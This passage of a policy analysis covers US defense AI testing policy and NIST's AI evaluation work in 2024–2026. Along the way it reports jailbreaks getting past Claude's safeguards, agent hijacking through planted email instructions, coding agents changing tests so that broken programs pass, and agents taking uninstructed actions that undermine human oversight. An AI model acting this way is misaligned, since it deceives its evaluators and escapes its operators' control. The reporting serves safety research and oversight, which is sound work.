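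Of the department's ethical principles for AI, only "reliable" mentions testing. That principle, reproduced in full in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Such testing is practical for software that finds trucks in drone video, because the testers know what a right answer looks like.

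The department promised to take steps, not to achieve a result, so "equitable" is a weaker commitment than it sounds. A team could balance its training images, document this, and still field software that made more mistakes about women than about men. "Responsible" describes people's conduct, which investigators usually judge after something has gone wrong.

### Turning principles into tests

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a 47-page plan for applying the principles in June 2022, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). DSIAC, a defense information center, lists the plan's six parts: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. The planners put testing mainly under warfighter trust because they saw it as a way to give troops good reasons to rely on a system.

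The plan also presented ethics as a way to adopt AI sooner. The Department of Defense (2022) wrote that its framework would help remove "uncertainty and hesitancy" and that it "enables us to move faster". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had made much the same case in 2021, and DARPA had made it earlier.

In January 2023 the department rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban them. It made "governable" much more concrete by requiring a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request instructions from an operator. Engineers can test this behavior on a range, and the directive required them to retest a weapon after significant changes, including changes from machine learning. Certain weapons needed approval from senior officials before development and again before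 fielding, although the deputy secretary could waive that review for an urgent military need.

The directive defined "responsible" less precisely. It required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the appropriate level depended on the weapon and the situation. Reviewers who accepted all the same test results could therefore still disagree about whether a weapon complied.

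In November 2023 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released a responsible AI toolkit, a voluntary process in which a project team identified its concerns, chose ways to assess them and kept monitoring the system in use. The toolkit gave teams a routine way to apply principles such as "equitable" and "traceable". A team worried about bias could choose a measure and record the results, but it also decided which results were acceptable.

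The Defense Department issued its testing guides last. In December 2024, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in the realistic trials that come late in a weapon's development. In early 2025, the department's research and engineering officials issued a guide to the tests that engineers run during design.

By then "reliable" and "governable" had become fairly ordinary engineering requirements, though each program still decided what failure rate was acceptable. Chatbots were also making "well-defined uses" harder to apply, because nobody could list in advance everything people would ask them. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million personnel access to commercial language models.

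### The cut to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered his department's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, less than six months after the office issued its AI manual. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

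Counts of the office's staff before the cut differ. The Washington Times (2025) reported 94 people, 82 of them civilians. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists authorized civilian posts that add up to 89 before the cut. Some of those posts may have been vacant. Members of Congress cited the same audit for a starting figure of 126 in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The office lost most of its civilians by any of these counts.

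| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the department had restored 15 of the 59 lost posts. Cyber assessment was almost back to its old size, while land warfare assessment had barely recovered. This is what one would expect if security framing had shaped the choice, since cyber tests are about adversaries. But the numbers are small, and the department may just have found cyber specialists hardest to do without.

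The number of weapon programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. The remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they had more programs to follow, some in fields they didn't know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Soldiers can plan around a weakness, such as a radar that fails in the rain, if they have read about it.

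Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that the department canceled all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, was doing for the office. The institute held the office's test data, so the staff had trouble accessing it for about two months.

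Some former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cut could speed up fielding but might remove a critical independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Others thought it would weaken the office's second opinions without necessarily affecting safety (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). The armed services still run the tests themselves. In a June 2025 letter to Hegseth, Warren predicted that the decision would "cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

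The cut is weak evidence of competition framing's influence. Hegseth's memo mentions an "America First defense strategy" but neither China nor AI, and it gives efficiency and speed as its main reasons. The department later acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, took part in the internal review. Still, the office deals with AI systems as parts of weapons, and the cut left it with far fewer people to apply its new manual.

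### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth put competition at the center of the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He began by quoting Trump's order on AI dominance and described adopting military AI as a race. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

The memo does not define alignment, which usually means that a system does what its operator intends. Hegseth did not estimate either of the risks he compared, or distinguish between a system that drafts letters and one that helps choose targets. One of his priority projects covers AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (finding and attacking a target).

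Several of his instructions affect how much testing a model could receive:

- The department had to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this would be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that did not come from a statute.
- Officials had to measure how fast projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions. Usage and mission impact would largely decide which projects kept their funding.

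Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers". His sentence lists data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He may have meant that testing itself was a blocker, or that officials should remove whatever was delaying tests. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the first reading.

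The waiver board matters because most of the responsible AI policy was never law. The department issued the principles, the toolkit and the directive on autonomous weapons. Congress had set the testing director's duties by statute, but Hegseth had already cut that office to what he considered the statute to require.

He gave responsible AI its own section, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he rejected diversity, equity and inclusion, and barred models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interfered with truthful answers or whose suppliers restricted lawful military uses. Officials had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. They also had to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

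Defense One (2026) described responsible AI and ethical considerations as among the blockers that Hegseth wanted to eliminate, which goes somewhat beyond the text of his memo. He kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed its meaning, and he neither repealed nor mentioned the five principles. He ordered a benchmark for objectivity but none for reliability, bias against groups of people, or an operator's ability to switch a system off. The objectivity benchmark fits the partisan explanation better than the competitive one, because a model's politics have little to do with whether it helps win a war.

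### Anthropic and the limits on use

The new contract terms led to a dispute over who decides what a model is fit to do. Anthropic had supplied models to the department under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

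In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the company's training and testing did not support either use.

He objected to autonomous warfare because he thought Anthropic's model, Claude, could not do it reliably, a claim that military testers could check. His objection to surveillance was partly that Congress had written existing law before AI changed what was possible, and no test of a model could settle that. Anthropic also described the limits as essential to its founding purpose, which is a statement of values.

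Hegseth replied that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. A serious argument for his position is that elected officials and courts, unlike companies, answer to the public for what the armed forces do. Thayer made a related point for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), warning of "operational uncertainty" when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

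On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to guard against sabotage by adversaries. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and might hide biases or backdoors. The department was now citing the unpredictability of AI as a reason to remove a supplier, less than two months after Hegseth had told it to accept imperfect alignment in return for speed.

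The department could investigate those fears through the tests that it and its cloud providers ran on each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Anthropic did not supervise these tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department's official record contained no discussion of the testing and no explanation of why it would miss hidden biases.

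That court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a different statute. The majority held that officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. At the May hearing, a judge in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

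On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The June 2026 export control on Anthropic's models was a separate matter.

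Under "any lawful use" terms, the contract no longer rules out uses that the supplier thinks its model can't handle safely, so the department's own testers have to find those uses. The 2020 principle of reliability called for testing within defined uses, but "any lawful use" sets almost no limits on what to test. The department also wants each new model in service within a month of its release.

### Race rhetoric and safety thresholds

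Nine months before the strategy memo, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* had already argued that talk of an arms race was leading the military to accept AI systems that its established safety standards would rule out. The paper came from Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

Their argument starts with how engineers decide "How safe is safe enough?" Someone first decides how much harm society will accept, and engineers can then show whether a design stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop this method during the Cold War. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The Defense Department has a comparable standard, MIL-STD-882, under which engineers must eliminate hazards where possible and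 minimize the rest. It also defines how much risk is acceptable.

Khlaaf and West also describe safety integrity levels, which rate how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it:

| Level | Permitted failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 in 100,000 |

Software that works 95 times out of 100 would reach only the lowest level, although 95 percent would be an excellent score on many AI benchmarks.

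No public body has set thresholds like these for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups set their own standards instead and defended them by pointing to China. They say familiar terms lost their meaning in the process. A safety case, for example, was traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. Some developers now use the term for arguments about general-purpose models.

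They object to general capability tests for the same reason. Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and do not certify vehicles in general. Likewise, a language model's score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of whether it can pick out a hospital in a list of targets.

Their main military example is Task Force Lima, which the department set up in 2023 to work out how to evaluate and use generative AI. The task force chose capability evaluations over traditional safety methods. In December 2024, the department replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", so the preference for quick trials began before Trump returned to office and Hegseth took over the department.

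Khlaaf and West's best argument is that Starr and his colleagues set strict thresholds during a real nuclear arms race, so rivalry does not by itself require looser ones. They also think lax standards would help adversaries, since unreliable and insecure systems give an enemy more to exploit.

The paper has thinner evidence on what the armed forces did. It relies largely on policy documents, developers' safety frameworks and earlier research, and its main example is a method of evaluation rather than a weapon that passed despite failing an older standard. Much of its criticism is of companies, which don't approve weapons. It is also dismissive of what AI could do for the military, a position that was easier to defend in April 2025 than it would be now. Hegseth's memo supports the paper's prediction about race rhetoric, but he accepted the extra risk openly and had no need to redefine a safety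 case. He did not mention MIL-STD-882, though a board that can waive non-statutory requirements could presumably waive parts of it.

### The case for moving faster

The department replies that delay can also get people killed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael thought the department had used too little AI in the past. If a working tool would have spotted an ambush, the delay harms the soldiers who didn't have it, and that harm won't appear in any test report.

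Hegseth also argued that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a year of testing could leave troops with an old model that makes more mistakes than the untested new one. This is a problem for any testing system designed for tanks and ships, which change slowly. He proposed learning from use in the field, with feedback "within days not years".

Field use reveals problems that laboratories miss, but users report only the errors they notice, and a language model's errors are often plausible. The usage figures that would guide funding don't capture these errors either, because an officer who relies every day on a tool that is sometimes wrong counts as a success. The approach suits office work, where someone can correct a bad memo later, much better than it suits weapons.

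Testing and speed may also conflict less than the memo implies. In a December 2025 report that the members of Congress cite in their letter, GAO treated practices such as involving testers early as essential to delivering equipment on time. It found these practices largely missing from the policies that cover most weapons spending. According to the letter, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

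### What one department's history can prove

Competition was a reason for the principles in 2019 and 2020 and for the memo in 2026. For several years, officials used competition to argue for more safety testing, so this framing does not always work against testing. They believed that troops would adopt AI faster if they had grounds to trust it, while Hegseth believed that requirements were holding adoption back. The department has not published a measurement that would show which of them was right.

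This history can't show how much of the change came from rivalry with China. Hegseth also wanted smaller offices and objected to diversity policies. He took over as the department was moving from narrow tools to general-purpose models, which would have made the 2020 principles harder to apply under any secretary.

Policy documents also do not show whether the AI in fielded weapons became less reliable. The testing office's annual reports would be among the best public evidence, but according to the members' letter, the department had removed all the unclassified ones from the office's website by July 31, 2026.

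## What NIST and the center published, and what dropped out

In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, the center published mostly on biology, hacking and software. After Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, it added a series of reports on Chinese models and several papers on how to measure AI. Its list of updates includes no test for discrimination from either period. The rest of NIST has apparently stopped issuing new guidance on bias, but it has continued to work on harm to ordinary users in narrower forms. Loss of control returned as a topic in October 2026 under a different name.

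### Counting the center's updates

NIST lists 21 updates from the center between November 2024 and early December 2026, five from before June 2025 and 16 from after. The table sorts them by main subject, using these rules:

- A report on a "PRC model", the center's term for a model whose developer is based in the People's Republic of China, goes under PRC models, whatever the center tested.
- Other work on dangerous abilities, attacks on AI systems, misuse, or agents that exceed their instructions goes under security testing. This includes guidance and requests for comment.
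- Advice or research on how to test or monitor AI goes under measurement method if it isn't limited to one kind of danger.
- New partnerships, task forces and networks go under agreements.
- Anything else goes under other.

| Subject | Before June 2025 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | 3: test of OpenAI's o1, misuse guidance, agent hijacking | 3: work with OpenAI and Anthropic, request for information on agent security, incident readiness |
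| PRC models | 0 | 5: DeepSeek's 2025 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Measurement method | 0 | 5: open research questions, an international network's list of practices, statistics, monitoring after release, uplift |
| Agreements | 2: government task force, international network | 2: General Services Administration, OpenMined |
| Other | 0 | 1: initiative on standards for AI agents |
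| Total | 5 | 16 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the uplift draft could go under security, because the best-known uplift studies measure how much AI helps people with weapons-related tasks. At least three of the five reports on PRC models also covered hacking or attacks on agents, so security made up more of the later work than its row shows.

The clearest change is that the center went from reporting on American models to reporting on Chinese ones. In 2024 it published tests of two American models. Since June 2025, every entry on the list that reports a named model's abilities has been about a Chinese model, with American models as the comparison.

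The center may have continued testing American models without publishing the results. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST described agreements that give the center access to developers' models before and after release and keep the results confidential. Most of the center's tests are unpublished, so a subject's absence from the list is only weak evidence that nobody studied it. Most of the Chinese models were free to download, so the center didn't need their developers' agreement to test them.

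The list also has a gap. The last entries before the center was renamed are from January 2025. The next one mentions Trump's Action Plan, so it can't be earlier than late July. During those six months, the White House was reviewing the work agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order, and Lutnick gave the center its new duties.

At least four publications from the period are missing from the list: the November 2024 test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, a January 2026 draft on benchmarks, and the May 2026 testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which ExecutiveGov reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Adding all four would make the totals six and 19 and raise the number of reports on PRC models to six, but it would not change the pattern.

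### The joint tests of 2024

The center was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) when it and its British counterpart (UK AISI) tested the two American models, which they could access before the public did. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on November 19, 2024, and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on December 18.

The institutes tested both models on biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Some tests were questions with known answers. Others treated the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Evaluators gave the model a task and software tools, and it reasoned in writing and proposed a command. The testing system ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. This continued until the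 model finished the task or ran out of steps.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: cyber challenges solved, of 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improvement made to a machine learning model (100% is the best humans had done) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
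| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American cyber challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The technical report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives the uncertainty of each score as a standard error:

Standard error = standard deviation of the task scores ÷ √(number of tasks)

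The standard error for 13 successes in 40 tasks is about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the difference between the two models. The o1 result is a little more informative because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

In biology, the center gave Claude multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. Without extra tools, Claude did much worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model also improved with tools. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

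Anthropic's worst results were on safeguards. The center used publicly available jailbreaks, which in most cases got the model to answer requests it should have refused. The British team could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

None of these tests looked for discrimination, loss of privacy or harm to a user's health. The institutes acknowledged that they had covered "a narrow set of domains". The narrowing was therefore well under way before the 2024 election, at least in what the center published. It wasn't just a response to Biden's October 2024 memorandum, because the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on October 22, two days before he signed it. His 2023 order had already named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what NIST should learn to measure.

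The day after the Claude report came out, the center announced a task force on testing AI for national security. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the task force's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Biden administration justified the task force partly as a way to maintain American leadership and keep adversaries from misusing American inventions. The first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included no civil rights, housing or consumer agency.

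This affected who helped with the tests. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) worked on the American cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security worked on the biology tests. The task force continued after the election and the renaming, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

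One exercise from 2024 had little to do with security. In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general questions in 14 languages. NIST said the institutes wanted to practice joint testing more than they wanted new results. They knew some of the benchmarks were already too easy to distinguish the best models.

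The 2024 reports included other models only to help interpret Claude's scores. US AISI and UK AISI had tuned their agent software mainly for Claude, which could put the other models at an arbitrary disadvantage, so they warned that their report "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities." A year later, the center used similar benchmarks to measure the US lead, and its main finding was that Kimi K2 Thinking still lagged behind leading American models.

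### Agent hijacking

If an AI agent handles someone's email, a stranger can send a message telling it to forward the user's passwords. The agent may obey because it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from other text. This is agent hijacking, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection.

The center published its first experiments on this in January 2025. To run realistic attacks, its staff built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of plausible files. They also released improved testing code.

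The center continued its research after changing its name. It helped analyze a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester could therefore learn more from one successful attack on a resistant model than from several on a weaker one.

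The center also built a program that attacks models automatically. It tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. The center measures security by how much effort the program needs to break in. This is better than using a fixed set of attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist those attacks without making it resist new ones.

In its March 2026 briefing, NIST used results from this program to show that PRC models were more vulnerable than American ones. This gave a line of Biden-era research a use that fits the competition framing well. But the tool works on any model, and someone choosing software for an office would want to know how vulnerable a model is regardless of their views on China.

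The center also looked for weaknesses in American products. Working with OpenAI, it found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. According to CyberScoop, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a hijacking technique. Although this is security work, it protects ordinary customers. It also counts against the idea that officials wanted to find problems only in Chinese models.

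### Misuse guidance

In January 2025, the center issued the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidance for developers on how to keep people from using powerful models to do serious harm. No final version appears on the center's list. In March 2026, NIST's list of the center's evaluation guidelines began with the next number in the series, 800-2. The guidance had probably stalled, though misuse was among the subjects the new administration had kept.

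NIST was planning two other guides, one on agent security and one on preventing distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which can be a cheap way to copy its abilities. Guidance against it fits the competition framing because it would help American companies keep their lead over Chinese imitators. There is also a safety reason for it. *AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 workshop presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), gives the example of someone using distillation to make a version of a model without its safeguards.

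### Papers on how to measure AI

In 2026 the center published three papers on evaluation in its AI 800 series. The first, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was a January 30 draft on benchmarks that software can run and score. It divides the work into deciding what to measure, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. The center wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also for officials and companies that use test results when they buy AI.

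The second paper, AI 800-3, is about statistics. According to ExecutiveGov, it separates two things a single score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, for a benchmark accuracy of 80 percent. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, the model's accuracy on that set is its generalized accuracy. The standard error for this estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so the generalized accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 percent. A rival's score of 84 percent would be weak evidence that the rival was better, though the gap might look decisive on a chart.

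The paper recommends considering a family of statistical tools called generalized linear mixed models, which can take account of differences between questions. In a very simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 73 percent chance when its ability is one unit higher. If such a formula suits the data, evaluators can fit it to the results to see which questions are hard and estimate the uncertainty more precisely.

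The third paper, AI 800-4, reviews how organizations monitor AI systems after release. The center based it on published research and workshops with practitioners. Such monitoring matters because the center tested Claude and o1 before release, when nobody could know how millions of people would use them.

Center staff had raised this problem earlier. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman ask how well pre-release tests predict a system's effects after release. They write that evaluators often neglect those effects and seldom involve the public. They also ask whether a test measures what people think it measures, since a score on mathematics problems may not show an ability to reason mathematically.

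These questions could have come from a program for protecting the public, but Keller and colleagues justify them as a way to speed up American innovation. Staff may have been describing useful work in whatever language officials preferred. NIST's March 2026 briefing partly supports that reading, because it matches the agency's AI projects to items in the July 2025 Action Plan, including agent hijacking experiments that the center had published six months before the Plan.

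### Measuring uplift

Keller and colleagues also wanted better ways to find out whether AI helps people do physical tasks, such as laboratory work in biology. The multiple-choice tests of 2024 couldn't measure this, because a model might answer many questions about viruses correctly and still be no help to a beginner who keeps contaminating the samples.

An uplift study compares people who use a model with people who don't. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random and give the second group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. If 30 percent of the first group complete the procedure and 20 percent of the second do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. These studies are slow and expensive because they need people, and their results can go out of date when a better model appears.

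The center issued its draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24. The draft continued the evaluation guidance under a new series number, SP 2400-801. NIST also renumbered its catalog of attacks on AI systems. On November 9, it released a draft of the new edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents (NIST, 2026).

In November 2024, NIST approved a report by an outside economist on how to judge whether AI standards are effective. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) gives the report's planned number as AI 100-7. In 2026, NIST issued a report by the economist on the same subject in a different series, which is for work by contractors and grant recipients. Someone looking for AI 100-7 might conclude that officials had suppressed the work, although it continued under a different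 number.

### Bias and discrimination

The center's list of publications includes no tests for discrimination under Biden, whose October 2024 memorandum directed it to address discrimination "as appropriate", or under Trump. Because the center had published no such tests before the 2025 instructions, any effect of those instructions on its published bias tests would be hard to see.

The rest of NIST had done more on discrimination. Its 2023 risk framework named fairness as a quality of trustworthy AI, and the generative AI companion from July 2024 covered harmful bias among other risks. The companion appears to be NIST's latest substantial guidance on the subject. In the March 2026 briefing, NIST mentioned the instruction to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework and said it planned a revised version, but it did not describe any project on discrimination.

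NIST had not withdrawn the framework, however. Its AI page still linked to the framework when NIST retitled the page "Super intelligence" at the end of September 2026. No new work on bias is coming out, but the old advice is still available, and an employer could follow it to check a hiring system.

Privacy fared differently from discrimination, although Biden's memorandum had mentioned both in the same sentence. NIST still works on privacy as part of cybersecurity. In March 2026 it listed privacy, data governance and security among the challenges of protecting a company's AI. That approach covers the theft of patient records from a hospital's AI system, but it is less useful to a patient who objects to the hospital putting the records into the system at all.

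The center did start to study one kind of slant in AI models. Its evaluations of PRC models measure how often the models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In a sense, this work has replaced bias research in the center's publications, but it doesn't measure whether a hiring system treats job applicants fairly.

### Harm to ordinary users

NIST's main program on how AI affects people in practice is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST started it in 2024, planning to study AI in everyday use by ordinary people as well as in laboratory tests. A system can pass a test and still cause harm if people misunderstand its answers or trust it for things it does badly.

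ARIA was still on NIST's list of research in a briefing on March 27, 2026, nine months after Lutnick renamed the center. That briefing is the last dated evidence of the program. NIST described ARIA's purpose as helping organizations judge the "positive or negative impacts" of the AI they use. The program belongs to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, and the center never ran it.

The laboratory also continued its work on synthetic content, meaning text, images and video that AI systems generate. Its GenAI program evaluates this content and the detection of fakes. Another program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, is meant to help examiners judge deepfakes consistently and to identify which detection tools are reliable enough for court. NIST set up a working group early in 2026, consulted forensic experts at the Secret Service, and planned to release a first set of test materials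 in September.

The emphasis had moved from the public to specialists. A label can warn people that a video is fake as they watch it, while a forensic tool helps only after someone has disputed the video and the dispute has reached an examiner. The technical problems overlap, so research for courts might eventually improve labels too, but NIST had removed labeling from its research agreement in 2025.

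The clearest recent reference to individual users came in the May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, where Raunak of the laboratory and Cihon of the center distinguished attacks on AI systems from harm from misuse or malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included false answers and flattery that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm.

However, they proposed to focus the resulting advice on "national security and public safety". Their working definition would count a chatbot encouraging one teenager to hurt himself as an incident. The advice would clearly cover a failure at a power station, but whether it would cover the chatbot case depends on how broadly NIST interprets public safety.

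More than 400 people attended the workshop, and NIST published a report on it in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the report as covering cyberattacks and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The report is the latest dated output that deals with harm to users, although only as part of a broad subject. Its list of future work begins with cybersecurity guidelines and help for model developers.

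The center was also studying AI in hospitals, schools and banks, where it can do a lot of harm to the public. In March 2026 it was preparing meetings with the White House science office on what keeps organizations in all three fields from adopting AI. Fear of harming patients may well be one obstacle, so the meetings could lead to safety tests. But they started from the question of how to get more AI into hospitals, and a hospital that hasn't noticed its AI system is harmful wouldn't report that harm as an obstacle.

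### Loss of control and deception

The 2024 tests addressed loss of control, though the institutes didn't use the term. They tested whether Claude and o1 could improve other AI models. In a memorandum issued two days after the Claude release, Biden identified the automation of AI development as a concern and called for tests of whether models could act maliciously on their own. The center did not publish a test of that ability.

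After Lutnick left autonomy off the center's list of duties, some related research continued as work on measurement. By March 2026 the center had published a study of agents that cheat on evaluations. A coding agent might, for example, change a test so that a broken program passes. Evaluators have an ordinary reason to study this, because cheating makes the scores wrong. It is also a small example of the larger worry, since the agent is pursuing something other than what its operator wanted. Raunak and Cihon also listed this kind of behavior, known as "reward hacking", as a malfunction.

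The subject returned openly on October 16, 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. They introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set on the task or undermine human oversight. The agent might spend money without permission, contact outsiders or break into another company's computers.

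The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes hijacking. If an attacker told the agent to take an action, they treat the action as instructed. A control incident therefore doesn't depend on an adversary, which makes the document a useful exception to the idea that security programs study only what enemies do. The definition also fits Lutnick's interest in "demonstrable" risks, because investigators can establish what the operator had allowed and what the agent did without having to infer the agent's goals.

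The ten practices are voluntary and are mainly for organizations that train or test capable agents on long tasks. The agencies advise them to restrict agents' access to networks, watch for ways an agent could copy a model, and build a way to shut agents down quickly. They also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws. After an incident, they advise developers to notify the government, share information with the public, and verify that the controls work before restarting the agent.

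NIST, NSA and CISA attribute the new problems mainly to agents' autonomy and their skill at hacking. This is fairly good evidence that growing capabilities shape what agencies study, because the same administration had left the topic off the center's list 16 months earlier. Security framing also helped the agencies take up the topic, since they published the work as cybersecurity guidance. Competition with China explains less, because the practices add work for developers and American companies have the most capable agents.

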